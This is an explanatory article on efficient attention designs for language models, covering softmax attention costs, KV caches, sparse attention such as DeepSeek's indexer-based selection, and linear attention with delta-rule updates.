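# Architectures beyond the Transformer: scalable attention, JEPA and what they would change for AI forecasts

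## What attention computes and what long inputs cost

The Transformer is the neural-network architecture behind almost every large language model in use. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it at Google for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central operation, attention, gives a model direct access to every part of its input by comparing each token (a word or piece of a word) with every earlier token. On long inputs, these comparisons require a great deal of computation. Even so, few developers have dropped attention. In December 2026, Raschka counted the attention mechanisms in 138 entries of his catalogue of language-model designs and found only one entry without self-attention (*Attention Mechanism Distribution*).

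Going "beyond the Transformer" can mean changing how a model stores and reads context, the text it has already processed, or changing what it predicts. Models of the first kind still predict the next token, but they read only selected earlier tokens or compress the past into a memory of fixed size. The best-known proposal of the second kind is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict the embedding of a missing or future part of its input. An embedding is the vector of numbers that a network computes for a piece of input. Despite the word "architecture" in its name, a JEPA usually contains Transformer encoders with ordinary attention, so changing the prediction target doesn't by itself reduce the compute needed for long inputs. The two changes are independent, and a developer could make both at once.

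### One layer, step by step

Text enters the model as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 37,000 entries in the English–German system of Vaswani and colleagues. A lookup table turns each token into an embedding, 512 numbers long in their base model. Attention alone does not account for word order, so the 2017 design also adds a signal for each token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of identically structured layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

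The attention part multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query encodes what information would be relevant at this position, the key encodes what a position has to match against, and the value carries the content to pass on. For the token at position $t$, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every position up to $t$, converts the scores into weights, and averages the values with those weights:

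$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i$$

The left-hand formula is the softmax, which makes every weight positive and the weights sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores in a moderate range. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients, the signals that training relies on, nearly vanish. The whole operation is called softmax attention, or full attention. It takes so much computation because the exponential ties each query to each key, so every new query needs a fresh sum over all the individual keys, which a summary prepared in advance can't replace.

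A layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The 2017 base model has eight heads of width 64. The layer joins the heads' outputs, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds the product to its input vector.

The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that widens it (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original Transformer), sets negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix that returns it to its initial width. Information moves between tokens only in attention. With typical proportions, the feed-forward part holds about three quarters of a layer's parameters, according to Jayswal's *Transformer Math*.

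After the last layer, a final matrix and another softmax turn the vector at each position into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Because each position uses only itself and earlier positions, a passage of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 predictions that the hardware can process at once. Recurrent networks, the standard before 2017, had to process the positions in order. Vaswani and colleagues emphasized this difference, and reported training their larger model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors.

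### Prefill and decoding

A model in use first processes the whole prompt in parallel (prefill), then generates output one token at a time (decoding). Long inputs strain the hardware differently in each phase.

During prefill, attention's computation grows quadratically with prompt length. A prompt of $n$ tokens contains $n(n+1)/2$ pairs of a token with itself or an earlier one, and every head in every layer scores all of them. That is about half a million pairs at 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion at one million tokens, so a prompt a thousand times longer needs about a million times as many comparisons.

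For a long time this hardly mattered, because the rest of the layer cost so much more. Vaswani and colleagues noted that self-attention needs less computation than a recurrent layer as long as the sequence is shorter than the vectors are wide, which was usually true of sentences in translation. (They already suggested restricting attention to a neighbourhood for very long sequences.) Jayswal's accounting shows where the balance tips in a modern layer. For $T$ tokens, vectors of width $D$ and a feed-forward part of inner width $F$, training one layer takes these amounts of arithmetic:

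- $18\,TDF$ for the feed-forward part
- $24\,TD^2$ for the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and the mixed output
- $12\,T^2D$ for comparing queries with keys and averaging the values

Only the last term contains $T^2$. It equals the sum of the other two when $T = 1.5F + 2D$, or $8D$ if $F$ is the usual $4D$. For a width $D$ of 8,192, this crossover is at 65,536 tokens. The count includes token pairs that the causal rule excludes. Software that skips them halves the last term, which moves the crossover to $16D$, or about 131,000 tokens. Both crossovers are the same for prefill, because training multiplies all three terms by the same factor.

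At 1,000 tokens, the comparisons add at most one to two per cent to such a layer's arithmetic. At one million, they take seven to fifteen times as much arithmetic as the rest of the layer. Many recent models reach the crossover at shorter inputs because they are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks and so have a smaller effective $F$.

Decoding has a different bottleneck, the KV cache. Each new token needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the model stores them in this cache instead of recomputing them at every step. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the cache's size in bytes for one sequence as 2 (for key and value) × tokens × layers that store keys and values × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number.

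Take a model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads of width 128, and 2 bytes a number. Each token adds

$$2 \times 60 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 245{,}760 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 246 kB. A million tokens fill about 246 GB, for a single user's session. Released models come close to these dimensions. In Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, the entry for MiniMax M2.7, a Chinese model of March 2026, shows 62 layers of full attention and 248 KiB a token (about 254 kB), which makes roughly 52 GB at its maximum context of 204,800 tokens. Arcee's 400-billion-parameter model matches the worked example exactly, with 60 layers and 240 KiB, but 45 of its layers use a sliding window and can discard old tokens, so its cache grows much more slowly on long inputs.

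A full-attention model must also read its entire cache to produce each new token, so all 246 GB move from memory to the processor at every step. Serving many users together does not reduce this traffic per user. Raschka points out that all requests on a server can share one copy of the model's weights, but every active sequence needs its own cache. In his example, the weights of Qwen3 8B, a small model, take up about 16 GB at 2 bytes each. Eight sequences of 32,768 tokens need about 36 GiB of cache, more than twice as much as the weights.

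A model may also fail to make good use of a long context window. Tan and colleagues note that a growing set of candidate tokens can interfere with retrieval and weaken recall of distant passages.

### Savings within full attention

Engineers have substantially reduced the computing resources that long inputs require while keeping the comparison of every token with every earlier one. Most of the savings come from shrinking one of the factors in the cache formula. Storing each number in 1 byte, for instance, would halve the cache in the worked example to 123 GB.

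The most common way to shrink the cache is to reduce the number of key-value heads. In the original design, each head has its own queries, keys and values. Grouped-query attention (GQA) keeps separate queries but lets a group of heads share one set of keys and values, and multi-query attention uses one set for all heads. The worked example already uses GQA. If the model has 64 query heads, eight share each key-value head, and the cache would be eight times larger without sharing.

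Multi-head latent attention (MLA), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, instead compresses each token's vector into a short latent vector. It caches only the latent vector and a small component for position, and derives every head's keys and values from the latent vector. The model doesn't have to rebuild the full keys and values at each step, because the matrices that would expand the latent vector can be merged with those on the query and output side. Raschka calculates that DeepSeek V3 caches 70,272 bytes per token, based on 512 latent numbers and 64 positional numbers in each of 61 layers, at two bytes per number.

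| Design | Cache per token | At one million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 64 key-value heads (no sharing) | 1,966 kB | 1,966 GB |
| Worked example, 8 key-value heads (GQA) | 246 kB | 246 GB |
| Worked example, 1 key-value head (multi-query) | 31 kB | 31 GB |
| DeepSeek V3, 61 layers (MLA) | 70 kB | 70 GB |

Sharing keys and values across heads lowers quality somewhat. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Transformers*, describe GQA and multi-query attention as less expressive, and say MLA offers similar savings and performs better. Most of the direct evidence for MLA comes from its developer, DeepSeek. Raschka reports that in DeepSeek's experiments on its V2 model, GQA appeared to do worse than unshared heads and MLA slightly better, though he would have liked to see the cache savings of MLA and GQA compared. Developers have widely adopted both. Raschka's December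 count lists the GQA family in 96 of the 138 entries and the MLA family in 36, though an entry can appear under more than one heading.

FlashAttention instead reduces the traffic between a graphics processor's large, slow memory and its small, fast one. A straightforward program writes the full table of scores to slow memory and reads it back to apply the softmax. For a million tokens, that table has a trillion entries per head. FlashAttention processes the table block by block in fast memory and keeps a running total for the softmax, so it gets the same mathematical result without ever storing the whole table. Fichtl and colleagues cite speedups of two to four times over strong baselines, and memory use that grows in proportion to length. The processor still makes every comparison, so the arithmetic of prefill remains quadratic. Similarly, GQA and MLA shrink the cache, but it still grows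 with every token.

### Loss, training compute and the scaling law

The compute needed per token matters to forecasts of AI progress because forecasters often predict performance from computing power. They link the two with a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's loss falls as training compute, data or parameters grow.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the reported training loss is the average over tokens. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 1.39 if the probability was one quarter. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A standard approximation is $C \approx 6ND$ for $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens. For each token, the forward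 pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, and computing the adjustments to the parameters takes about twice as many operations. A model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens therefore needs about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The approximation leaves out attention's quadratic term, so it works for contexts well below the crossover length but gives only half the true compute at the crossover.

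In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers of many sizes and found that loss follows a power law in each of these quantities, provided the others are not the bottleneck. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates their exponents as 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. Ten times the parameters cuts the loss by about 16 per cent, and ten times the data by about 20 per cent. Each further tenfold increase cuts the loss by the same percentage, so the curve is regular but each further step is expensive.

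Later work added a floor:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes $E$ as the loss of an ideal model, which is due to the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the error from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the error from having finite data.

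The fits are less reliable than their precision suggests. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study recommended increasing both about equally. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the difference to Kaplan's team leaving embedding parameters out of the parameter count, since they make up a sizeable share of the total in small models.

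Both of those studies fitted the formula to Transformers, and other architectures could have different constants. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) compares architectures using a simplified curve with only a coefficient and an exponent. A design that improves only the coefficient saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, while one that improves the exponent saves a larger fraction as training runs grow.

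## Sparse attention: reading only selected earlier tokens

Sparse attention removes most of the comparisons between tokens, whereas grouped-query attention, latent compression and FlashAttention keep them all. Each token attends to only a selected subset of the earlier tokens, and the softmax runs over that subset alone. The designs differ mainly in how they select the subset.

### Sliding windows and other fixed patterns

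The simplest way to select tokens is by position. In sliding-window attention, each token reads only the most recent $w$ tokens. The layer then makes about $n \times w$ comparisons for $n$ tokens, and it can discard the keys and values of older tokens. With a window of 128, the size DeepSeek uses in its V4 models, a million-token prompt needs 128 million comparisons per head instead of 500 billion.

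A stack of such layers can carry information further than one window, because each token's vector contains information from its neighbours in the layer below. Forty layers with a window of 128 could in principle connect tokens about 5,000 positions apart. The practical reach is much shorter, and DeepSeek uses this in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). When the stored window of a conversation is missing, the serving software recomputes only the last 128 tokens, although an exact reconstruction would need 128 times the number of layers. DeepSeek reports a negligible loss of quality.

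Other fixed patterns add a few long-range links. Tan and colleagues describe Longformer, which adds global tokens that every position can read, and the Sparse Transformer, which adds reads at regular intervals. The Sparse Transformer makes roughly $n\sqrt{n}$ comparisons in total, or a billion for a million tokens. StreamingLLM combines a window of recent tokens with the first few tokens of the input, where trained models tend to place a lot of attention.

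Fixed patterns need little compute and are easy to run efficiently, but developers choose them before the input arrives. If the clause that answers a question is in the middle of a long contract and the pattern has no link to that position, the layer can't read the clause directly.

### Learned selection in DeepSeek Sparse Attention

DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) selects tokens by content. DeepSeek describes it in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Each layer gets an indexer, a small scorer with its own queries and keys. For the current token $t$ and an earlier token $s$, the indexer computes

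$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{H} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(q^I_{t,j} \cdot k^I_s\right)$$

where $H$ is the number of indexer heads, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the weights $w_{t,j}$ depend on the current token. If two heads produce dot products of 3 and −2, and their weights are 0.5 and 0.8, the score is $0.5 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 0 = 1.5$. DeepSeek picked ReLU for speed.

The layer then keeps the $k$ tokens with the highest scores (2,048 in V3.2) and runs ordinary softmax attention on them. All attention heads in a layer share one selection, since DeepSeek's latent attention stores a single entry per token for all of them. On inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the layer keeps every token, so its output is the same as full attention's.

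To train the indexer, DeepSeek started from a finished full-attention model, V3.1-Terminus, which could already handle 128,000 tokens. It froze this model and trained only the indexer to imitate its attention. The target for each token was the model's attention weights, summed over all heads and rescaled to add up to one. The loss used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a softmax of the indexer's scores was from this target. This warm-up ran for 1,000 steps on 2.1 billion tokens.

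DeepSeek then switched on the selection and trained the whole model for another 944 billion tokens. The indexer continued to learn only from imitation, and the rest of the model only from next-token prediction. Next-token prediction is poorly suited to training the indexer, because the indexer's scores affect the output only by determining which tokens are selected, and no gradient passes back through an all-or-nothing selection.

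Later models rely less on a full-attention phase. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with full attention for its first trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and gave the larger V4-Pro a longer phase. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the first step.

### The saving at one million tokens

For an input of one million tokens and $k = 2{,}048$, the main attention handles about 2 billion pairs of tokens in prefill, instead of 500 billion with full attention. In decoding, it reads 2,048 entries for each new token, 488 times fewer than full attention would.

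The indexer, however, still has to score every earlier token to decide which ones to select. This takes 500 billion comparisons in prefill and a million for each new token, so the indexer's compute grows with the square of the context length, as full attention's does.

Each of the indexer's comparisons takes much less arithmetic than one in the main attention. V4-Pro's indexer has 64 heads of width 128, so scoring one entry takes $64 \times 128 = 8{,}192$ multiplications. The main attention has 128 heads of width 512 and uses every entry twice, once as a key and once as a value, which takes 131,072 multiplications, or 16 times as many. Scoring a million tokens therefore takes as much arithmetic as 62,500 comparisons in the main attention. Adding the 2,048 entries that the layer reads gives 64,548, so the saving in decoding is about 15-fold. The indexer accounts for 97 per cent of the remaining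 arithmetic. It does more arithmetic than the main attention once the input exceeds about 33,000 tokens, and the saving can't exceed 16-fold at any length.

That ceiling depends on the shape of the main attention, and DeepSeek's heads are unusually wide. In a conventional layer whose heads add up to a width of 8,192, a full comparison takes only 16,384 multiplications, so the same indexer would save at most half of the arithmetic. However, DeepSeek runs the indexer in 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, so counting multiplications overstates the compute it needs.

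DSA keeps the whole KV cache, because any earlier token might be selected later, and also stores an indexer key for each token. But the model reads much less of the cache at each step. With a context of one million tokens and 576 two-byte numbers cached per token, full attention reads about 1.15 GB per layer for each new token. DSA reads about 0.13 GB, nearly all of it indexer keys, if each key has 128 one-byte numbers.

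### Selecting blocks and compressing the past

Selecting individual tokens scatters the reads across memory, which is slow on graphics processors. Several designs therefore select blocks of neighbouring tokens. In DeepSeek's earlier Native Sparse Attention (NSA), as Tan and colleagues explain it, each layer has three branches. The first compresses blocks of tokens into summary entries and attends to all the summaries. The second reads the original tokens of the blocks whose summaries received the most attention, so NSA needs no separate indexer. The third attends to a sliding window of the most recent tokens. The layer then adds the three results, weighted by learned gates.

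MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA) uses an indexer to select which blocks of earlier tokens to read. The Chinese developer MiniMax put it in 57 of the 60 layers of MiniMax-M3, which has 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. The indexer scores individual tokens and gives each block the highest score among its tokens. Each group of heads that shares keys and values selects its own blocks. The layer can then read memory in regular chunks, but the indexer still scans every token. Alibaba's Qwen Sparse Attention shortens the scan by averaging the indexer keys of neighbouring tokens before scoring them. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses blocks of four tokens, which cuts the scan to a quarter. Attention then reads the original tokens in the selected blocks. Any block design reads some tokens unnecessarily when only one token in a block matters.

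DeepSeek-V4 also compresses the content that attention reads. It alternates two kinds of layer:

- Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) stores one entry for every four tokens. Each entry is a weighted average over eight tokens, its own four and the four before them, with weights that the model computes from the tokens. An indexer scores these entries, and attention reads the top 512 in V4-Flash or the top 1,024 in V4-Pro.
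- Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) stores one entry for every 128 tokens, and attention reads all of them without any selection.

Both CSA and HCA layers also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed. At one million tokens, a CSA layer in V4-Pro scores 250,000 entries and reads 1,024 of them, while an HCA layer reads about 7,800. The model therefore combines a coarse view of the whole input with a finer view of selected parts. Compression also shrinks the cache, but Tan and colleagues point out that details lost when tokens are merged generally can't be recovered.

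Getting these savings in practice takes specialised software. *StreamIndex* (2026) reports that every public CSA implementation its authors knew of ran out of memory at 64,000 tokens or more on a single H200 processor, which has about 140 GB. The programs failed before attention started because they stored all of the indexer's intermediate scores. At 65,536 tokens, one score for each combination of query, compressed key and indexer head comes to about 69 billion scores, or 137 GB at two bytes each. *StreamIndex* avoids storing the whole table, much as FlashAttention does for the softmax, by selecting the top scores as they are computed.

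### Reusing a selection in later layers

The scan is the main remaining computation, so developers have looked for ways to run it in fewer layers. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) notes that neighbouring DSA layers select strongly overlapping sets of tokens. *IndexCache* (2026) uses this overlap by running an indexer in only some layers, while the others reuse the selection from the nearest earlier layer that has one. Removing indexers at regular intervals can delete an unusually important one, so the method uses sample text to find which removals raise the loss least. A second version trains each remaining indexer to imitate the attention of all the layers that use its selection.

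GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, use this method. Each has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026), in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, count 21 indexers for 78 layers. LongCat-2.0, from Meituan, combines reuse across layers with a two-step search that uses approximate scores to find promising blocks, then selects tokens inside them. It also reserves part of the selection for the start of the input and a recent window, so more of the reads are contiguous. *HISA* (2026) likewise replaces DSA's full scan with a hierarchical search and leaves the attention step unchanged.

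V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters in its main network, goes furthest. Two of its 40 layers use only a sliding window. Four layers scan the whole context and store keys and values for the layers after them. Another four select a new set of 512 entries from up to 16,384 candidates found by an earlier layer's scan. The remaining 30 reuse the latest selection. Since only four layers store long-range keys and values, and three of those merge tokens in pairs, the model keeps 2.5 entries per token. In 4-bit precision these take 890 bytes, so a million tokens take 0.89 GB, compared with 70 GB in DeepSeek V3.

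The table below compares the designs for one new token after a million earlier ones, averaged over layers. It counts each indexer comparison as one sixteenth of a full comparison. That ratio follows from the published head sizes of V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash, but it is an assumption in the two DSA rows.

| Design | Keys scored by the indexer | Entries read by attention | Total, in full comparisons | Saving |
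|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | none |
| DSA, k = 2,048 | 1,000,000 | 2,048 | 64,548 | 15× |
| DSA, 21 indexers for 78 layers | 269,000 | 2,048 | 18,900 | 53× |
| V4-Pro (CSA and HCA) | 125,000 | 4,500 | 12,400 | 81× |
| V4.1-Flash | 64,000 | 614 | 4,600 | 216× |

These counts cover only attention arithmetic, and the rest of the model's computation is unchanged. For the whole of V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek calculates that the arithmetic per generated token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 to one million tokens.

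### Quality and cost against full attention

The comparison between V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp, the first release with DSA, comes closest to a controlled test at large scale. Both have 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DSA is the only architectural difference. DeepSeek gave both models the same post-training and found that V3.2-Exp did not perform substantially worse on short or long tasks. Their ratings on ChatbotArena, where users vote between anonymous answers, were also close in November 2025.

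Outside evaluators tested both models on long inputs that were new to the models. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, and did better on several measures in Fiction.liveBench, which uses long stories. These gains may not come from sparse attention, because V3.2-Exp was also trained on 946 billion more tokens, all in sequences of 128,000 tokens, and that alone could improve long-context performance. The results are good evidence that reading only 2,048 of 128,000 tokens did no visible harm on these tests, but weaker evidence that selecting tokens improves performance.

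DeepSeek's comparisons at one million tokens are between sparse models. On LongBench-V2, a long-context benchmark, the base version of V3.2 scored 40.2, V4-Flash 44.7 and V4-Pro 51.5. V4-Flash outscored V3.2 despite being much smaller, with 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. But DeepSeek also changed the training data, the optimizer and other parts of the architecture, and the comparison includes no full-attention model. Tan and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that sparse attention can match full attention when the model is trained with it and the number of selected tokens suits the task.

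DeepSeek measured V3.2's cost by benchmarking its live service on H800 processors, priced at 2 dollars an hour, and reported a significant speedup on long inputs. For short prompts, V3.2 runs a full-attention routine with a mask that imitates DSA, because that is faster. The headline cost figures for V4 are estimates from its design. At one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of V3.2's arithmetic per generated token and 10 per cent of its cache, and V4-Flash needs 10 and 7 per cent. The arithmetic figures weight operations by their precision, but actual speed also depends on memory traffic and software. For example, they don't include the time a layer waits for the indexer to finish before it can start its attention step. *Multi-layer Indexer* removes this wait by letting each layer use the previous indexer's selection while its own scan is still running.

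### When the indexer misses a token

Sparse attention gives every token outside the selection a weight of exactly zero, while full attention gives every earlier token some weight, however small. If a layer reads 2,048 tokens and the indexer ranks the only relevant one 2,049th, the layer can't use it for the current query. Selection can also fail with a perfect ranking if the answer depends on more tokens than the layer may read, as could happen when counting every error message in a long log.

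Missing a relevant token doesn't necessarily ruin the answer, because the token stays in the cache and may be selected by other layers with their own indexers or by the next query. Reusing selections weakens this protection. In GLM-5.2, a miss carries over to every layer that shares the indexer. In V4.1-Flash, no layer in the upper half of the network can attend directly to a token outside the pool of 16,384 candidates, unless the token is within the recent window. DeepSeek applies the same restriction during post-training so that the model can adapt to it.

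DSA's training does little to correct the indexer directly when it misses a relevant token. In the long second stage, the imitation loss covers only the selected tokens, so a token that the indexer wrongly leaves out adds nothing to the loss, however much attention it would have received in the full model. Only the short warm-up compares the indexer with attention over the entire context.

Researchers who speed up the scan usually report recall, which *AttentionIndex* (2026) defines as the fraction of the indexer's exhaustive top $k$ that a faster method recovers. A recall of 100 per cent means the faster method reproduces the indexer's choice, but recall does not measure whether the indexer chose the right tokens.

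A needle test comes closer to answering that question. The tester hides a fact in a long text and asks the model for it. The text must be longer than the selection, since otherwise the layer reads everything. Kvedaras and Rasymas ran such a test on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next while studying how to transfer a cache from one model to another. The model recalled 91 per cent of the needles with its own cache. With a translated cache, it recalled 88 per cent using its own indexer keys and 87 per cent using approximate keys predicted from the other model's cache. Small errors in the keys therefore rarely pushed a needle out of the selection, though this was a single training run. The misses are harder to attribute to the selection, because only 12 of the model's 48 layers use sparse attention. The other 36 compress the past into a memory of fixed size, which can also lose a needle.

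## Linear attention and state-space models: a memory of fixed size

Most sparse-attention designs still store an entry for every token or small group of tokens, and an indexer has to scan these entries. In linear attention and state-space models, each layer instead keeps a fixed-size table of numbers, called the recurrent state, and updates it at every token. The two families come from different fields, but their recent models perform nearly the same computation.

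### From a sum over tokens to one matrix

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential that ties each query to each key in softmax attention with a plain dot product:

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{i \le t} v_i\,\left(\phi(k_i)^\top \phi(q_t)\right)}{\sum_{i \le t} \phi(k_i)^\top \phi(q_t)}$$

The function $\phi$ makes every number in the queries and keys positive, so the weights are positive too. It turns a positive number $x$ into $x + 1$ and a negative one into $e^x$.

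Every term in the numerator now ends with the same factor, $\phi(q_t)$, which can move outside the sum:

$$\sum_{i \le t} v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top \phi(q_t) = \left(\sum_{i \le t} v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top\right)\phi(q_t)$$

The sum in brackets doesn't contain the query, so the layer can build it up as tokens arrive, before it knows what a later token will look for. Each term is an outer product, a matrix that contains every number in the value multiplied by every number in the key. Many later models drop $\phi$ and the denominator, which leaves

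$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t\, q_t$$

The matrix $S_t$ is the recurrent state. The layer writes to it by adding an outer product and reads from it by multiplying it by the query. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier generation of linear-time layers kept only a vector. For a head of width 128, the outer product enlarges the memory from 128 numbers to 16,384.

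Linear attention doesn't reproduce softmax attention. Katharopoulos and colleagues point out that an exact match would require $\phi$ to produce infinitely long vectors.

### What the fixed size saves

With keys and values of width 128, linear attention takes 16,384 multiplications per new token to update the state and another 16,384 to read it, whatever the length of the input. Softmax attention takes 256 multiplications for each earlier token, or 256 million after a million tokens, which is about 7,800 times as many. The two take the same number of multiplications at 128 tokens. In prefill, linear attention's total arithmetic grows only in proportion to the length of the prompt.

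Katharopoulos and colleagues reported that linear attention gave similar quality to softmax attention on image generation and speech recognition, and generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster. The speedup would be smaller against a modern softmax model with a KV cache, whose work per step grows in proportion to sequence length. The softmax model they describe recomputes attention for all earlier positions at each step, so its work per step grows with the square of the length.

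The state takes as much memory as the unshared keys and values of 64 tokens. Sharing or compressing keys and values shrinks the cache but not the state, so the state then takes as much memory as the cache of a longer input. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 69 linear-attention layers, each with 96 heads and a 128 × 128 state per head. Together the states hold 108.5 million numbers, or 434 MB at 4 bytes each. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, an article from the developers of a widely used program for serving models, gives a matching figure of about 54 MB on each of eight processors. The states of one linear-attention layer take as much memory as roughly 5,500 tokens in one of the model's latent-attention layers. At a million tokens, the latent-attention layer needs about 180 times as much memory as the linear one.

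A fixed state also complicates serving. When many requests begin with the same instructions, they can share the KV cache for those instructions, since each request only appends to it. A recurrent state changes with every token, so one request would corrupt a shared state for the others. SGLang therefore saves read-only copies of the state at certain points and gives each request its own copy to modify.

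### Interference and decay

Plain addition can mix together values stored under the same key. Suppose each key has two numbers and each value has one, so that $S$ is a single row. Storing 3 under the key (1, 0) makes the state (3, 0), and reading the key returns 3. If the model then stores 7 under the same key, the state becomes (10, 0), and reading the key returns 10. In SGLang's example, a text that first places someone in Beijing and later reports a move to Shanghai would leave a mixture of both cities in the state.

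Different keys interfere as well. Store 3 under (1, 0) and then 5 under (0.6, 0.8). The state is (3, 0) + (3, 4) = (6, 4), so the first key returns 6 instead of 3, and the second returns $0.6 \times 6 + 0.8 \times 4 = 6.8$ instead of 5. In general, reading with a query $q$ returns

$$S_t\,q = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$$

so every stored value leaks into the answer in proportion to the overlap between its key and the query. Leakage disappears only if all the keys are perpendicular, and a head with keys of width 128 has room for at most 128 such keys.

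Softmax attention can suppress the same leak. With the longer query (10, 0), the two keys score 10 and 6, so their weights become 0.982 and 0.018 and the result is 3.04. In unnormalised linear attention, the longer query would multiply the whole answer by ten, including the error.

Decay gates reduce the build-up of old content. Before each write, the layer multiplies the state by a number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1:

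$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

With $\alpha = 0.99$, a stored value keeps 37 per cent of its strength after 100 tokens and almost none after 1,000. With $\alpha = 0.999$, it keeps 37 per cent after 1,000 tokens. Tan and colleagues describe RetNet as giving each head its own fixed decay, so different heads cover different lengths of history. Gated Linear Attention computes the decay from the current token, which lets the model keep its memory through filler and clear it when the subject changes. It also has a separate decay for each key channel, or position in the key vector.

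Decay gates can't correct a particular entry, though. With $\alpha = 0.9$ before the second write, reading a key after storing 3 and then 7 under it still returns 9.7 instead of 7. A stronger decay would bring the answer closer to 7 but would also weaken every other entry in the memory.

### The delta rule

In 2021, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber applied the delta rule to linear attention, in a design now known as DeltaNet. The layer first reads what the state already returns for the new key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value:

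$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The layer computes $\beta_t$ from the current token to set how much of the difference to write. For a key of length one, reading the memory with that key after the update returns $(1 - \beta_t)$ times the old output plus $\beta_t$ times the new value. With $\beta_t = 1$, the new value replaces the old output. The update is also a step of gradient descent on the squared error of the memory's output.

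With $\beta = 1$, the example now works as follows.

- For 3 and then 7 under the same key, the state returns 3 before the second write, so the layer adds a difference of 4. The key then returns 7.
- For 3 under (1, 0) and then 5 under (0.6, 0.8), the state (3, 0) already returns 1.8 for the second key, so the layer adds only 3.2 times that key. The state becomes (4.92, 2.56). The second key returns exactly 5, and the first returns 4.92.

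The error on the first key falls from 3 to 1.92. Some interference remains because the keys overlap, so correcting the answer for one changes the answer for the other.

With this rule, the correction to the value returned for a key grows with the square of the key's length. If the memory returned 3 for a key of length 2, storing 7 with $\beta = 1$ would overshoot to 19. Models avoid this by scaling their keys to length 1.

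### Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention

The delta rule changes only what the memory returns for queries that overlap with the current key. After a change of subject, outdated associations under other keys remain until later writes happen to reach them. Gated DeltaNet, from Yang and colleagues, combines the correction with a decay gate:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

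Here $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\alpha_t = 1$, this is the delta rule with its terms rearranged. With $\alpha_t$ close to zero, the layer clears nearly the whole memory in one step. But each head applies a single decay to its entire state, so it can't let one part fade while preserving another.

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Moonshot's Kimi team developed for its models, replaces that single number with a separate decay for each key channel:

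$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

The matrix $\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)$ has the decays on its diagonal and scales each column of the state by its own factor. If all the factors are equal, KDA reduces to Gated DeltaNet, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes. If the layer in the worked example keeps the first channel whole and halves the second, the state (4.92, 2.56) becomes (4.92, 1.28). The first key still returns 4.92, but the second returns 3.98 instead of 5.

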